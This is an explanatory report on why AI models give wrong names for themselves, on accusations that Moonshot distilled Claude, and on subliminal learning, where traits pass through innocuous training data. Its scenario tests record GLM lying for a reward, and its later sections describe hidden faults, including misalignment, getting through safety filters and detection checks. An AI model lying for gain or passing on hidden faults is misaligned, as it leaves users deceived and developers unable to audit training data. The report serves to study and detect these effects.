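Anthropic's models sometimes give the names of Chinese rivals. In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek to another. In the larger survey, Claude Opus 4.8 also gave wrong names only in Chinese.

*Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (2026) describes a user who suspected that an unofficial reseller had replaced Claude with Qwen, but Opus 4.8 still called itself Qwen when the user tested it through Anthropic's own API. Another user got the correct name by asking in English. The article attributes the errors to some mix of contaminated training data, sensitivity to the prompt and possibly request routing. It treats the inconsistency of the errors as evidence against distillation.

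The larger survey suggests that the provider is unlikely to be the main cause. Error rates for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 were about the same through Anthropic's API, OpenRouter's connection to Anthropic, and Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. But Opus 4.8 made significantly more errors through Google's Vertex service, so the provider can still affect the rate.

Chinese text from the web, combined with less thorough identity training in Chinese, is a simpler explanation than distillation for errors that occur only in Chinese. Distillation is still possible, because a company could use another model's answers only for its Chinese training data, but a single teacher would not readily explain why Sonnet gave two different names. Qwen2.5 models had the opposite pattern, with high error rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but none in Chinese, their developer's main language.

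Claude has also used Qwen's name, so anyone who takes Kimi's use of Claude's name as proof of distillation should explain how the two cases differ.

### Kimi and Claude

Kimi's errors are more consistent. In the larger survey, 95–100% of the wrong names given by Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in English, sometimes in reply to just "hi".

Some users' reports of Kimi calling itself Claude may result from the tools they used rather than from Kimi's training. China-US Focus notes that Moonshot's API accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so developers can connect tools made for Claude to Kimi by changing a web address. Such a tool might send a system prompt containing Claude's name. The surveys used no system prompt, so this would not explain their results.

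Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The seven-model study of "You are Claude" prompts, in which K3 called itself Claude in four of ten unprompted runs, tested it on July 17. Ten answers say little about the underlying rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

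Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.4 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The interval assumes that the answers are independent, and it applies only to the phrasing of the question that was used.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at about the same time. K3 called itself Claude in seven of 48 samples, while his Qwen and GPT comparison models never did in 48 samples each. The interval for K3's rate is 7% to 27%. The real uncertainty is larger because most of its Claude claims came from one phrasing, but the two tests together make a chance result unlikely.

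Greenblatt also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. K3 produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models did not call themselves by these identifiers. Zhong's student models, which were trained without Claude's name, did not usually get the version right either.

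K3's training data therefore probably contained the identifiers. Some commentators argued that this text came from API logs, where the identifier would appear beside Claude's answers. But programmers also put these identifiers in public code and documentation, so K3 could have learned them in pre-training. Comparing K3 with its base model would help to distinguish these explanations.

The Qwen comparison is also less useful than it seems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, with over 151 million exchanges observed between May and July 2026. If Greenblatt tested one of these versions, it might have been trained on Claude's answers but not given Claude's name because its identity training was better.

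Greenblatt's results suggest a gap in Kimi's identity training too. When K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company it should not claim as its maker, that company was OpenAI about three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 mainly to avoid the once-common claim to be ChatGPT, which would leave it more likely to say it is Claude.

### The accusations against Moonshot

Five months before K3's release, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These requests focused on reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision.

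These records, if accurate, are much stronger evidence than Kimi's name, because they concern what Moonshot did rather than a possible effect of it. The alleged quantity is also large enough to matter. Lambert puts the size of fine-tuning datasets at around one million prompts, and Zhong changed some models' names with only 1,000 answers. However, Anthropic competes with Moonshot and published its conclusions without the underlying records. It also can't directly see which exchanges Moonshot trained on.

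On July 22, 2026, the White House made a more specific accusation. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between ways of reaching US models and avoid detection. The blogger ignacyr pointed out in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* (2026) that Kratsios gave no public proof.

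Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Anthropic had made Fable public on July 1 and Moonshot had launched K3 on July 15, leaving "JUST 15 DAYS" to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports this reply and quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected to the lack of evidence and to calling distillation theft, since model outputs aren't under copyright. The copyright objection doesn't bear on whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

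China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, and argued that distillation was common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

The short time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 is a good argument against Fable having shaped most of K3's training, though its exact length is disputed. According to ignacyr, Kimi says it was 37 days, not 15. Even two weeks could be enough to add some of Fable's answers late in post-training. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, because developing a model's post-training takes much longer than collecting the first answers.

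Earlier Claude models are more plausible teachers than Fable. Kimi had called itself Claude since K2, long before Fable was available, and the identifier in Greenblatt's test belonged to Opus 4.5. Xian's reply therefore addresses the White House's accusation but not Anthropic's earlier one. Lambert also argues that Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers fine-tune them on text that includes Claude's reasoning. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged K3 "somewhat distilled", though he was assessing its abilities more broadly.

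### Requests that Moonshot may have sent to Claude

Another accusation complicates all tests of Kimi through Moonshot's own API. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. It also alleged that Moonshot had saved some of the exchanges to train its own models.

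If Moonshot forwarded some of the test questions to Claude, the answer "I'm Claude" would have been correct. One might expect a mixture like six Kimi answers and four Claude answers from a service that sends some requests to each model. But Anthropic doesn't identify the ten days, and nobody has shown that the identity tests were among the forwarded requests.

Two findings give reason to doubt that forwarding explains everything. The identifiers K3 gave in Greenblatt's tests differed from those real Claude models gave for themselves. And in the seven-model study's deception scenarios, 95% of Kimi's answers contained an em dash, compared with none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. If Claude had written 40% of Kimi's answers and punctuated them like Sonnet, no more than 60% could have contained an em dash. The em dash argument is weaker if Opus uses more em dashes than Sonnet, or if Moonshot forwarded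 identity questions but not the scenarios.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek of forwarding requests as well, but mainly from users of coding tools such as Claude Code. That can't easily explain why DeepSeek V3 called itself ChatGPT.

Kimi's claims to be Claude had disappeared when the seven-model study's researchers repeated their test on July 20. K3 gave its own name in all ten answers to the direct question, and the researchers found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers across four conditions. The ten answers alone would not have established a change, because even if the true rate had stayed at 17%, the lower end of the earlier interval, there was about a 16% chance of seeing no Claude claims in ten. The results from the other conditions make a real change more likely.

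The researchers suspected that Moonshot had made a fix on the server. It could have added a hidden prompt, changed how it routed requests or replaced the weights, and the test can't distinguish these. Running the same K3 weights on independent hardware, with an empty system prompt, would show whether the model itself still gives its name as Claude. The model is expensive to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Mowshowitz.

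Training on Claude's answers remains the most likely explanation for why Kimi has given Claude's name across several releases. The consistency of the behavior supports this, but Anthropic's account records are stronger evidence. The public evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers in particular is much weaker.

### Telling GLM and Kimi that they are Claude

If a model has learned Claude as a separate character, giving it Claude's name might make it behave like that character. The seven-model study tested this using "You are Claude" prompts. Its most detailed results compare Kimi K3 with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

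The researchers asked about six topics that are politically sensitive in China. They also used five scenarios that offered the model a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asked whether the model had finished summarising a document and said that only candidates who answered yes would get the job.

| Share of answers | GLM, no prompt | GLM as Claude | Kimi, no prompt | Kimi as Claude | Real Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
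|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored on Chinese politics | 17% | 85% | API blocked most questions | API blocked most questions | Over 95% |
| Deceptive | 63–69% | 22% | 1% | 1% | Near zero |
| Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% | 88% |
| "I appreciate" | 11% | 61% | 21% | 23% | 1% |
| Em dash | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% | 0% |

GLM changed a great deal, although it had given its own name in all ten runs without a system prompt. Some of the changes were not specific to Claude. When the researchers told GLM only that its developer was in the West, 62–81% of its political answers were uncensored, compared with 27% when they said the developer was in Beijing. GLM seems to have adjusted its answers to the country it was told it came from.

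Prompts that didn't mention Claude also reduced deception. A prompt containing only the date reduced GLM's rate from 69% to 43%. Prompts that called it a helpful assistant, ChatGPT or GLM reduced the rate to between 20% and 40%, and the 22% rate when it was called Claude was not statistically distinguishable from these. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model a system prompt and an assistant's role. The tests used fictional situations with obvious rewards for lying, so they measure a narrow kind of dishonesty.

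GLM's style became more like a caricature of Claude's. It used more of the phrases about being direct that Sonnet uses, but also far more em dashes and expressions of appreciation, which Sonnet hardly used in these scenarios. GLM could have learned this caricature from public text about Claude, so the change doesn't prove that Zhipu trained it on Claude's answers.

Kimi called itself Claude without prompting, but when told to use the name, it accepted it in only five of ten runs, and its conduct and style hardly changed. It was already as honest as Sonnet in the scenarios, but GPT-5.2 was too, so this honesty isn't evidence that it came from Claude. Kimi may have picked up Claude's name without a separate Claude character, or its training may have blended Claude's answers into its ordinary assistant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also reveals little about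 Kimi's political views, because Moonshot's API blocked 40 of the 48 questions before they reached the model. On the one topic that got through, Xinjiang, Kimi gave the Chinese government's position.

### Estimating distillation from a model's outputs

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation with two tests. The first used prompts designed to get past a model's identity training and counted answers that contradicted its real identity, such as those giving another model's name. The second measured how closely its responses resembled GPT-4o's. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

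These scores can reflect pre-training text as well as distillation, since either can lead a model to contradict its identity or give answers that resemble GPT-4o's. Lee and colleagues found higher scores in base models than in aligned ones. Developers usually fine-tune on a teacher's answers in post-training, so a base model's higher score may reflect AI text in pre-training and the lack of identity training.

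Tests that look for a particular teacher are more promising. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat and colleagues (2026) developed statistical tests for whether a model was distilled and from which teacher. Their method allows for the possibility that none of the candidates was the teacher, which matters because an investigator's list may not include the real one. They report new evidence of possible distillation involving DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Alibaba's QwQ.

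Two students of the same teacher can resemble each other, as Sun and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models did, even though neither learned from the other. An investigator who compared only the two students might mistake one for the other's teacher. Investigators should therefore include likely common teachers among the candidates and check that the models' release dates make it possible for the proposed teacher to have taught the student.

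### A procedure for judging a case

1. **Check which model is answering.** Run the weights independently if they are available. Otherwise, compare several providers and send a one-word message to look for hidden prompt text. Record the provider and date, since a fix can appear within days.

2. **Ask enough questions.** Use several phrasings and languages, with repeated samples and no system prompt. Forty wrong names in 100 independent answers would give an interval of about 31% to 50%, much narrower than the result from ten. Report each phrasing separately in case one produces most of the errors.

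3. **Count every name.** Note whether the model keeps giving one wrong name or switches between several. Ask about invented names as well, to measure how readily it agrees with a suggestion.

4. **Test the base model and earlier releases.** A wrong name in the base model points to pre-training text. One that becomes common only after post-training makes fine-tuning data more likely, although ordinary assistant training can also bring out a name learned earlier, as it did in OLMo.

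5. **Look for evidence other than the name.** The developer's data records are best, followed by account records that outsiders can examine. Tests of response similarity can help if they include several possible teachers and allow for none of them being right.

6. **Judge the specific accusation.** Evidence that a model trained on some of Claude's answers doesn't show that it trained on Fable's, or that it took on Claude's character. If the name is the only evidence, leave the cause open. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, because identity training can hide it.

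## Checking for traits that the training text does not show

A developer can know which model wrote the training text and still not see everything a student model will learn from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can pick up its teacher's preference for a particular animal by training only on lists of numbers the teacher wrote. *Nature* published a version of the paper on 15 April 2026, according to Nature Asia's summary in Japanese (2026). The effect is usually strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model, so it is relevant to choosing whether to train a model on its own answers or on another model's.

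### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

Most later work follows the original procedure, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe in four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
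3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining answers. It starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The effect can be very large, but it varies widely between experiments. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a small LoRA adapter on 25,800 sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had a preference for cats, and the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, Nief and colleagues found no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, produced students that named the teacher's animal almost every time.

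Cloud and colleagues also trained students on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, and the students produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that code and written reasoning can carry traits too. Most of the traits tested are simple preferences, however, and according to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say it is unclear how more complex traits would pass from teacher to student.

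Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait from the numbers, either by asking language models to judge the data or by putting many examples into a model's prompt. Shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that their order matters. In much smaller models, the frequency of each number can carry part of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. Pythia models with 160 million parameters still showed 40–92% of the original transfer, and OLMo models with a billion parameters showed 5–36%.

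### The argument from shared ancestry

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output for an input x with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The teacher's output for x then differs from the student's by about Jd.

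If the student reduces the squared error ½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + d)‖² by one gradient step of size η, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d$$

The inner product of this step with d is

$$d^{\top}\Delta\theta\approx\eta\,d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if x has nothing to do with the trait. The expression for the step follows from the analysis in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

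This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the second of which controls a liking for owls, and d = (0.1, 0.2). If the model's output on number prompts depends equally on both weights, with J = (1, 1), the step is η(0.3, 0.3), which increases the student's liking for owls. If J = (3, −1) instead, the step is η(0.3, −0.1). Its inner product with d is still positive, at 0.01η, but the student's liking for owls decreases.

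The argument assumes that:

- the teacher and student have the same architecture and starting weights;
- d is small enough for the linear approximation to hold;
- the student matches the teacher's complete outputs under squared error;
- the student takes one small step of ordinary gradient descent.

Language-model experiments break several of these assumptions. The student usually sees sampled tokens instead of complete outputs, and it trains for hundreds of steps. When a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights don't change. Blank and colleagues offer a way to connect this last case to the theory. They found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that training gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

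A student with a different starting point from the teacher's lacks this protection against moving the wrong way. Its weights usually differ from the teacher's by far too much for a linear approximation to hold. Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations. A vector for a trait generally helped a model predict its own biased number sequences, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

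*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the argument still holds after the first training step. The teacher was a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training did not use. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It recognised 55.3% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%.

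On 78% of steps, the direction that improved the match to the spare outputs also improved digit recognition. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but over many steps this slight overlap was enough to improve digit recognition. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

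In other networks, students pick up very little from a teacher even when they share its starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gave teachers a hidden fault, confusing trousers with sandals, and trained students only on the teachers' digit outputs. A narrow fully connected network passed on about 41% of the fault, but two convolutional networks passed on almost none. The convolutional networks' digit outputs barely reflected the weight changes behind the fault, much as in the owl example with J = (3, −1).

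### Transfer between different models

The original experiments found little transfer between unrelated models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen hardly changed after training on numbers from GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia models to find out which parts of a shared history matter for transfer. Some pairs had the same initial weights, some were pre-trained on data in the same order, and some shared neither.

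For each pair, they compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
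| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared ancestry is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference in Pythia. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain between different models was even smaller than the medians suggest. A few runs gained much more, up to 86 points between models with the same initial weights and 61 points between models that shared neither weights nor data order. But the largest gains between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The advantage of a shared model was smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that differed in both initial weights and pre-training text.

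On-policy distillation gave a different result. The student wrote ordinary text, and a teacher with a preference for bears scored each token. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But this signal is less hidden than the one in the numbers, because the teacher's scores include its probabilities for animal words. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers left those words out. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, it almost disappeared in one direction.

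An unrelated teacher's preferences can therefore enter through the scores alone.

### Hidden faults in self-generated data

In the standard experiment, the teacher is the student's own model with extra text in its prompt, so its number sequences are self-generated data. If this closeness between teacher and student helps such data pass on a model's intended character, it can also help the data pass on the model's hidden faults.

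The risk of introducing a new fault by this route comes from differences between the writer and the student. If both have the same weights and the same prompt, d is zero and the answers can't introduce one. But suppose a developer finds that a checkpoint has become deceptive and returns to an earlier one, keeping the training answers that the faulty checkpoint wrote. Then d is the change the developer wants to undo, and training on those answers could bring part of it back. Repeated rounds of self-distillation could give such a fault more chances to build up.

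Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report an experiment close to this case, which an automated research system designed and ran. The system fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, then kept only the answers that a GPT-4o filter judged safe. After training on these, a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions that combined text and images. The rate was 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a copy trained on a normal teacher's safe answers.

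The control with a normal teacher rules out damage from fine-tuning on laboratory advice in general. The filter could still have missed some unsafe advice, so the result doesn't prove that the fault spread through text with no visible connection to it. A developer who relied on the same filter would have had the same problem whether or not it missed any.

### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. LoRA changes each weight matrix along only a small number of independent directions, and this number is called the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained all the weights.

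Feng and colleagues traced the weakness at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. With 25,800 sequences, a student whose weights were all trainable named the cat only 3% of the time, compared with 87% at rank 1. But with 500,000 sequences, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and when all the weights were trainable.

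Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Their result contradicts a claim by Blank and colleagues that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the size of the update for each weight.

Training settings do strongly affect how much transfers, and that part of the LoRA argument still holds. Feng and colleagues suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change that helps the student predict all the sequences at once. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can memorise the sequences instead. More examples or a lower rank make memorising harder. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

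Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so these figures show what is possible more than what is typical. Still, 500,000 examples is only half of Lambert's estimate of the size of a fine-tuning dataset.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers written by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. An empty prompt is right for testing a model's name, but it could hide a trait that users would see in the finished product.

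Results are mixed on whether keeping a student close to its original behaviour reduces transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from the original model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. This substantially reduced transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, however, it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Feng and colleagues found that penalising weight changes increased transfer and that, in a test of preference training, a stronger penalty on changed predictions did too. The methods differ in what they penalise and when, so a developer would need to test a penalty on the actual training run before relying on it.

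### When the student acquires a related trait

A test for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student has learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, then measured how training changed the student's probability for every option in the category. (Yiqiao Zhong is not the Ziqian Zhong who studied model names.) In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of these, that option belonged to the same group as the favourite, such as a similar colour. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student favour green.

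They measured gains relative to each option's starting probability, which can make a small rise in a rare answer look large. But other options often had higher final probabilities too. All their teachers and students came from the same checkpoint, so the pattern may differ between models.

This makes it harder to check for traits that matter more than a favourite colour, such as flattery and dishonesty. If those two traits were related as emerald and green are, a flattering teacher might produce a student that is more dishonest but hardly more flattering. Nobody has shown this in these experiments, but the possibility is a good reason to test a range of related conduct.

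### Phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues found a kind of hidden transfer, which they call phantom transfer, that works between unrelated models. They had teacher models that favoured a person, country or religion answer ordinary requests, then removed answers that appeared to reveal the preference. The table shows how often students from three model families named the teacher's favourite after training on answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B. Control students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named it.

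| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The Gemma student wasn't consistently more susceptible than the others, so common ancestry can't be the main explanation. Filtering and rewriting the answers also didn't remove the preference, and no defence applied only to the data stopped it consistently.

Later work suggests that the preference was visible in the text after all. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up studies, by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues, that attribute the transfer between models to subtle traces in the meaning of the answers. People and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data. For example, an answer that mentions "bin liners" instead of "trash bags" is weak evidence of a British writer, but a student trained on thousands of answers can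 learn from many such clues together.

Phantom transfer is closer to the way students adopt a teacher's name from ordinary answers, where any model that has learned what the traces suggest can respond to them. It therefore doesn't show that meaningless numbers pass traits freely between unrelated models. Transfer through number sequences seems to depend more on accidental connections inside one model. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The noise should have weakened a signal that relied on meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

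Using a teacher from another model family should therefore reduce the risk from signals like those in the numbers, but it does not protect against faint traces of meaning. It also introduces the other model's style and possibly its name.

### Checking the data with a model's activations

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

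Developers can use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to look for traits that the wording of the training answers does not show. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. The developer runs both the training answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts through the model. If the training answers lie further along the direction, training on them may strengthen the trait. Comparing the two sets helps to separate the effect of the answers from that of the prompts, since a question about crime, for example, may produce unusual activations whoever answers it.

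Hadley and Gultepe applied a comparison of this kind to number sequences. Their measure can be written as

$$\text{score}=\cos\left(\bar h_{\text{training}}-\bar h_{\text{own}},\;v\right)$$

Here h̄_training is the untuned model's average activation on the biased teacher's answers, and h̄_own is its average activation on answers it wrote without the bias. The vector v is the direction for a particular animal. The researchers found it by asking the model about each of 55 animals and subtracting the average activation from the activation for that animal. A score near 1 would mean that the two sets of answers differ in the direction of the trait, and a score near 0 would mean that they don't.

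The researchers couldn't tell from the scores which animal the teacher preferred. Gradients, which give the direction in which training would push the activations, matched the teacher's animal in Gemma when the researchers had created the bias with a steering vector. The match was less clear in Llama. When the bias came from a system prompt, the gradients weren't useful in either model. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing which animals to look for.

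A high score on such a check is a good reason to examine or remove data, but a low score doesn't show that the data is safe. The check should be more useful for answers with faint traces of meaning, as in phantom transfer, than for number sequences.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces a check that doesn't require a list of suspected traits. It searches for the system prompt that makes the training answers most probable. If a model wrote the answers under a prompt about loving cats, no other prompt should make them more probable on average, even when all the answers are numbers.

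A method called SALVE first learns a set of input vectors that replaces the system prompt and helps the model predict the data. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds up the best description sentence by sentence. In tests on four animals, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven established methods for finding prompts never identified it, and an eighth did so in seven runs.

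SALVE also found the trait in some datasets that had not changed the student. This can serve as an early warning, because the same data might affect a student trained with different settings. When Hu and colleagues mixed biased sequences with unrelated data, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture still affected the student. It was less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector. A fault that developed during training may be even harder to find, since there may be no short prompt that describes it.

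### Testing a trial copy

The most direct check is to train a trial copy of the student with the settings planned for the real run, because a dataset's effect depends on the training settings. The trial should also use the same amount of data as the real run, as Feng and colleagues' results with 25,800 and 500,000 sequences show. A small sample could appear harmless even if the full dataset is not.

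The trial copy needs a control trained on similar answers from a teacher model without the suspected trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that even data from a teacher with no preference could change how likely a student was to express a trait. It also found that traits could appear and then fade during training, so testing only the final checkpoint can miss them.

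The questions should include everyday tasks. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other ordinary answers. Testers should ask each question with the system prompt used in training, with the one planned for release, and with no system prompt.

Testers need many samples to detect a rare fault. If the control shows a fault in 2% of answers and the trial copy in 5%, they need about 590 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Developers should also record which checkpoint and system prompt produced each training answer. If the trial reveals a fault, they can directly test the model that wrote the data and remove everything it wrote under the same conditions.

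## Training on the model's own answers: what is kept, and why

A short calculation shows that fine-tuning a model on its own answers should, on average, change nothing if the developer samples the answers in the ordinary way and keeps all of them. This is why developers use self-generated data to preserve what a model already does, and why they have to filter or alter that data to teach the model anything new.

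### The average update is zero

Fine-tuning on an answer y to a prompt x moves the weights θ in the direction that makes y more probable, which is the gradient of log p(y | x). If the model wrote the answers itself, each possible answer turns up with probability p(y | x). The average direction is then

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

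The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Training on any single answer would change the model, but the changes cancel out across all the answers.

Suppose a model gives its own name with probability 0.9 and another name otherwise. Training on an answer with its own name pushes the log-odds of that name up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and training on an answer with another name pushes them down by 0.9. If a share q of the training answers contain its own name, the average push is

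$$q(0.1)-(1-q)(0.9)=q-0.9$$

The model's own data has q = 0.9, so the push is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For data that gives the name only 20% of the time, the push is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Piskorz and colleagues derive the same rule for every token: under forward KL, the push on a token's logit is the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's.

When a model trains on its own answers, the average update is zero for every weight, so it can't cause side effects either. Zhong's students changed their names after training on another model's everyday answers, which contained no names, because the updates that taught them that model's way of answering also affected what they said about themselves. If Zhong had included a student trained on its own answers, the name it gave itself should have changed little.

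The calculation holds only if the answers are sampled at a temperature of 1 and the developer trains with the same prompt that produced them. Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, and only a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example would give its own name about 98.8% of the time, and training on those answers would raise the log-odds by 0.088. The result still holds if the developer leaves out some prompts, because the average is zero for each prompt separately, but leaving out some answers changes the average.

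The push is also zero only on average. Ten sampled answers might contain the model's own name seven times instead of nine, which gives a push of −0.2. Over many updates this noise can damage a model, as the next section explains. But saved answers pull the model back when it drifts. If later training lowers the probability of its own name to 0.6, answers saved when it was 0.9 give a push of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3.

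### Getting a model to learn from its own answers

If a model learns nothing from its own unaltered answers, the developer has to filter them, have the model reword existing material, or give the model extra context while it writes or scores answers.

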